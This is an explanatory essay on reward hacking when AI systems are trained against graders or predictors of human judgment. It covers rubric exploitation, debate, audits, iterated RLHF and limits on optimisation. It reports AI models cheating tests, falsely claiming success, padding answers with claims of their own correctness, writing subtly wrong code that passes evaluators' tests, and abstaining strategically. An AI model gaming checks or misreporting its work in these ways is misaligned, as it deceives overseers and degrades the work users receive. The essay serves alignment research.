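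A better grader makes fewer mistakes of its own, but it doesn't fix flaws in the rubric it uses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with a weak grader and with a strong one, and had three leading models check the results. With the weak grader, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the gain had disappeared by step 450. With the strong grader, performance kept improving. The three models also compared answers from before and after training with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and under 9%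 went to correctness or to leaving things out.

A predictor that is accurate on a hold-out test may still fail as a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a score. They beat simpler ones on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once an AI was trained against them.

Predicting slower judgments doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In one version of the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, but training the AI with it still made wrong answers more convincing. People had judged ordinary answers, whereas the reward model then scored answers that training had selected for scoring highly.

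### Ordinary questions and the questions that training produces

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Benjamin Hilton of the UK's AISI analyzed a similar problem in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and people judge individual steps of the argument. They considered the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Whether this assumption holds depends on which questions we count. People might err on 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters have a reason to steer the argument toward those questions. If training makes those questions 50 times as common, people will be wrong half the time even if their judgment is as good as before.

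The effect is limited in the selection example because choosing the best of n outputs makes any type of output at most n times as common. A trick found in 0.1% of ordinary outputs can therefore appear in at most 10% of winners when n = 100 (the exact maximum is 9.5%). At n = 1,000, the limit is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

A limit on K gives much weaker protection. For a fault with an ordinary frequency of ε, the highest frequency p that a given K allows satisfies

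p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) = K.

With ε = 0.1% and K = 3.6 (the K for picking the best of 100 outputs), p is about 62%. So a training method that moved the AI's outputs just as far overall could produce the trick six times as often as picking the best of 100 does. Gao and colleagues also found that K is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more K than picking the best output did.

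The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows errors concentrating in this way. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. During training, among criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, the share that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which count all criteria, but the rise was measured the same way throughout, and the grader hadn't changed. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

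As a remedy, Irving and Hilton propose requiring arguments to survive some human error. The debater who attacks a claim may overwrite people's answers to any questions it chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. The claim stands only if its defender can still win. To enforce the limit, a frozen copy of the attacker states which answers it would overwrite in a random sample of questions.

In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could estimate ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes answer more accurately, so their answers can help to estimate the error rate if researchers know which distribution of questions matters. For a predictor of Alice's verdicts, the sample should come from the questions that the trained AI raises, which developers can observe. They would have to repeat the estimate as training changes those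 questions, and it would miss any mistakes that the team and Alice both make. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, though he said this wasn't ideal.

The same reader worried that an attacker could use its whole allowance on the few answers that matter. If a debate depends on 20 facts about one obscure subject, questions about those facts are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the attacker could overwrite all 20 answers and make a true claim lose.

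### When approval is a poor guide

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, applies the concern about human error to AI systems that do safety research. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which humans misjudge in systematic ways. An example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI's behavior. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether an image contains a bus.

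If people train an AI on their approval of such work, the mistakes that remain will be the ones they tend to miss. Some may also look unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Scientists have eventually corrected many errors through iteration, such as the belief that light travels through an invisible ether. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong conclusion about an AI's safety could lead to a dangerous deployment before anyone corrects it.

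Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose we start 50% confident that an AI is safe, and ten papers each report evidence that is twice as likely if it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the AI is unsafe falls to 1 in 1,025. If they all repeat the same evidence under the same assumption, they count as one paper, and the chance is 1 in 3. Someone who approves each paper separately could miss the overlap.

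Since approval isn't reliable enough, developers could instead train the AI on easier tasks and hope that its skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, an AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new test. Developers would have to predict whether this works, because they can't directly check performance on the harder task. Weak-to-strong experiments could measure how well training carried over only because the researchers had correct answers to compare with. The other alternative is to break hard tasks into easier ones, but some of the parts will still require difficult judgments, and somebody has to combine the results.

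The argument is mostly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues cite error rates for models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so the rates don't show how many go unnoticed. To study unnoticed errors, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge. Researchers could train an AI on non-experts' approval and then ask experts how good its work really is.

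*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. More time should help most with limited attention. It can also help people acquire expertise, though even a month may be too short. Disagreements about values may persist however much time people have.

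### Random slow audits

In an audit, people slowly judge a random sample of the AI's outputs. The sample should come from the trained AI. In the selection example, 9.5% of the outputs chosen from sets of 100 use the trick, so auditing 30 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Only one in 1,000 ordinary outputs uses it, so the same chance requires auditing about 3,000. At five hours per output, the first audit takes 150 hours and the second about 15,000.

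Even if thirty audits find no fault, almost 10% of outputs could still have one, which may be far too many if the fault is dangerous. Auditors may also fail to recognize the fault. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could write their own tests, but after training, the model sometimes wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test they tried.

AI judges can make audits cheaper. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model's answers received high scores because they included claims that they were correct. When a language model regraded the answers and had to quote supporting text, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. This kind of check can run on every output, but it misses faults that both judges overlook.

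Retraining the AI until the audits come back clean may only teach it to produce faults that auditors miss, as with deception detectors. Some auditors and methods should therefore be kept out of training.

### Fresh slow labels on the AI's own outputs

Developers can also update the predictor with slow judgments of the trained AI's outputs, as Christiano's 1% rule does continuously. If the AI has started inventing sources, the new labels will include examples of Alice rejecting them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from four rounds to eight would then help only as much as going from one to two, but would require four times as many additional labels.

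Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. With enough optimization, true quality collapsed after one round but stayed above its starting level after four. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained. Keeping all the earlier labels and restarting the AI from its original version in every round worked best. An AI that had already over-optimized was hard to repair with further training.

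Each round of this experiment used labels for answers to 1,000 instructions. If each label took a person five hours, four rounds would take 20,000 hours and cost $2.5 million at the $125 an hour that *JudgmentBench* used for lawyers. The simulated raters were also right by definition. Real labels would correct the predictor's mistakes about what Alice would conclude, but any mistakes she still makes after five hours would remain in the reward.

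### Penalties for uncertainty

A predictor that estimates its own uncertainty can lower its scores accordingly. In the selection example, an output with a score of 5 and an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected quality of 5/(1 + 4) = 1. An output with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected quality of 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so it is the better choice.

Developers can estimate the error by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. A stricter version uses only the lowest of their scores. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging their scores did not clearly beat the latest model alone. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as retraining on all the labels.

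This method requires several models to score every output, and it penalizes good but unusual ideas because the models disagree about them. Its main limit is that it can't detect errors the models share. Suppose all the models were trained on 20-second ratings by people who never checked sources. They may all give about 8 points to an output that cites an invented source. If their disagreement suggests an error of only 0.1, the adjusted score is still about 7.9.

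### Limits on search

Developers can stop optimizing before the predictor's errors start to lower quality. In the example with the trick, choosing from ten outputs instead of 100 lowers quality by 0.3 points, while choosing from 1,000 lowers it by 1.8. Another common way to limit optimization is to penalize K. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early and didn't improve quality for the same K, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

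The right limit depends on how many labels the predictor has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Optimizing far beyond K = log M gains little and risks over-optimization. The number of labels also has a weak effect on the best possible result. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range of their experiments, raises √log M by only 40%. The formula fit the experiments well, but the labels again came from a reward model, and the researchers left tests with human preferences for future work.

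Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast how much optimization will raise human ratings before anyone tries it. They model the gain as A√K + BK, where K is the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues found the same form for picking the best output. A measures how well the predicted scores track human ratings, and B is negative if the gain starts to level off. They estimate both from a few hundred items that have at least two human ratings each. On one set of text summaries, the forecasts were off by 0.017 points on average, when the actual gain averaged 0.215.

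They checked these forecasts only up to K = 0.10, and even choosing the better of two outputs gives a K of about 0.19. When they trained a small model, the gain was only about half of what ideal optimization would have achieved at the same K. Developers can use the method to judge whether gentle optimization is worthwhile, but not to find where stronger optimization becomes harmful.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric asks for. It peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the three checking models gave their highest scores, whereas the training reward usually kept rising to the end. But those three models also used the rubric, so the signal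 can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

### Deferring to people

An AI can also defer to Alice when a predicted verdict is too uncertain. If it handles a million requests and defers on 1% of them, Alice has 10,000 decisions to make. At five hours each, they would occupy 25 people full-time for a year. If she spends 30 seconds on each instead, she is making the same kind of fast judgments that the predictor was meant to improve on.

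Deferral also depends on the predictor noticing its own uncertainty. It does nothing about an invented source that the predictor confidently scores at 8.

Developers also have to decide how to reward deferral. If deferring earns nothing, the AI will guess, but if it always earns more than a mediocre answer, the AI may learn to pass on difficult questions it could have answered well. *Better Call Reward* describes its legal model's reward hacking as a form of "strategic abstention". Developers can check for excessive deferral by making the AI answer a random sample of the questions it deferred on and having people judge those answers slowly. They should do this where a wrong answer can't cause harm, because the AI will have been right to defer on some of the questions.
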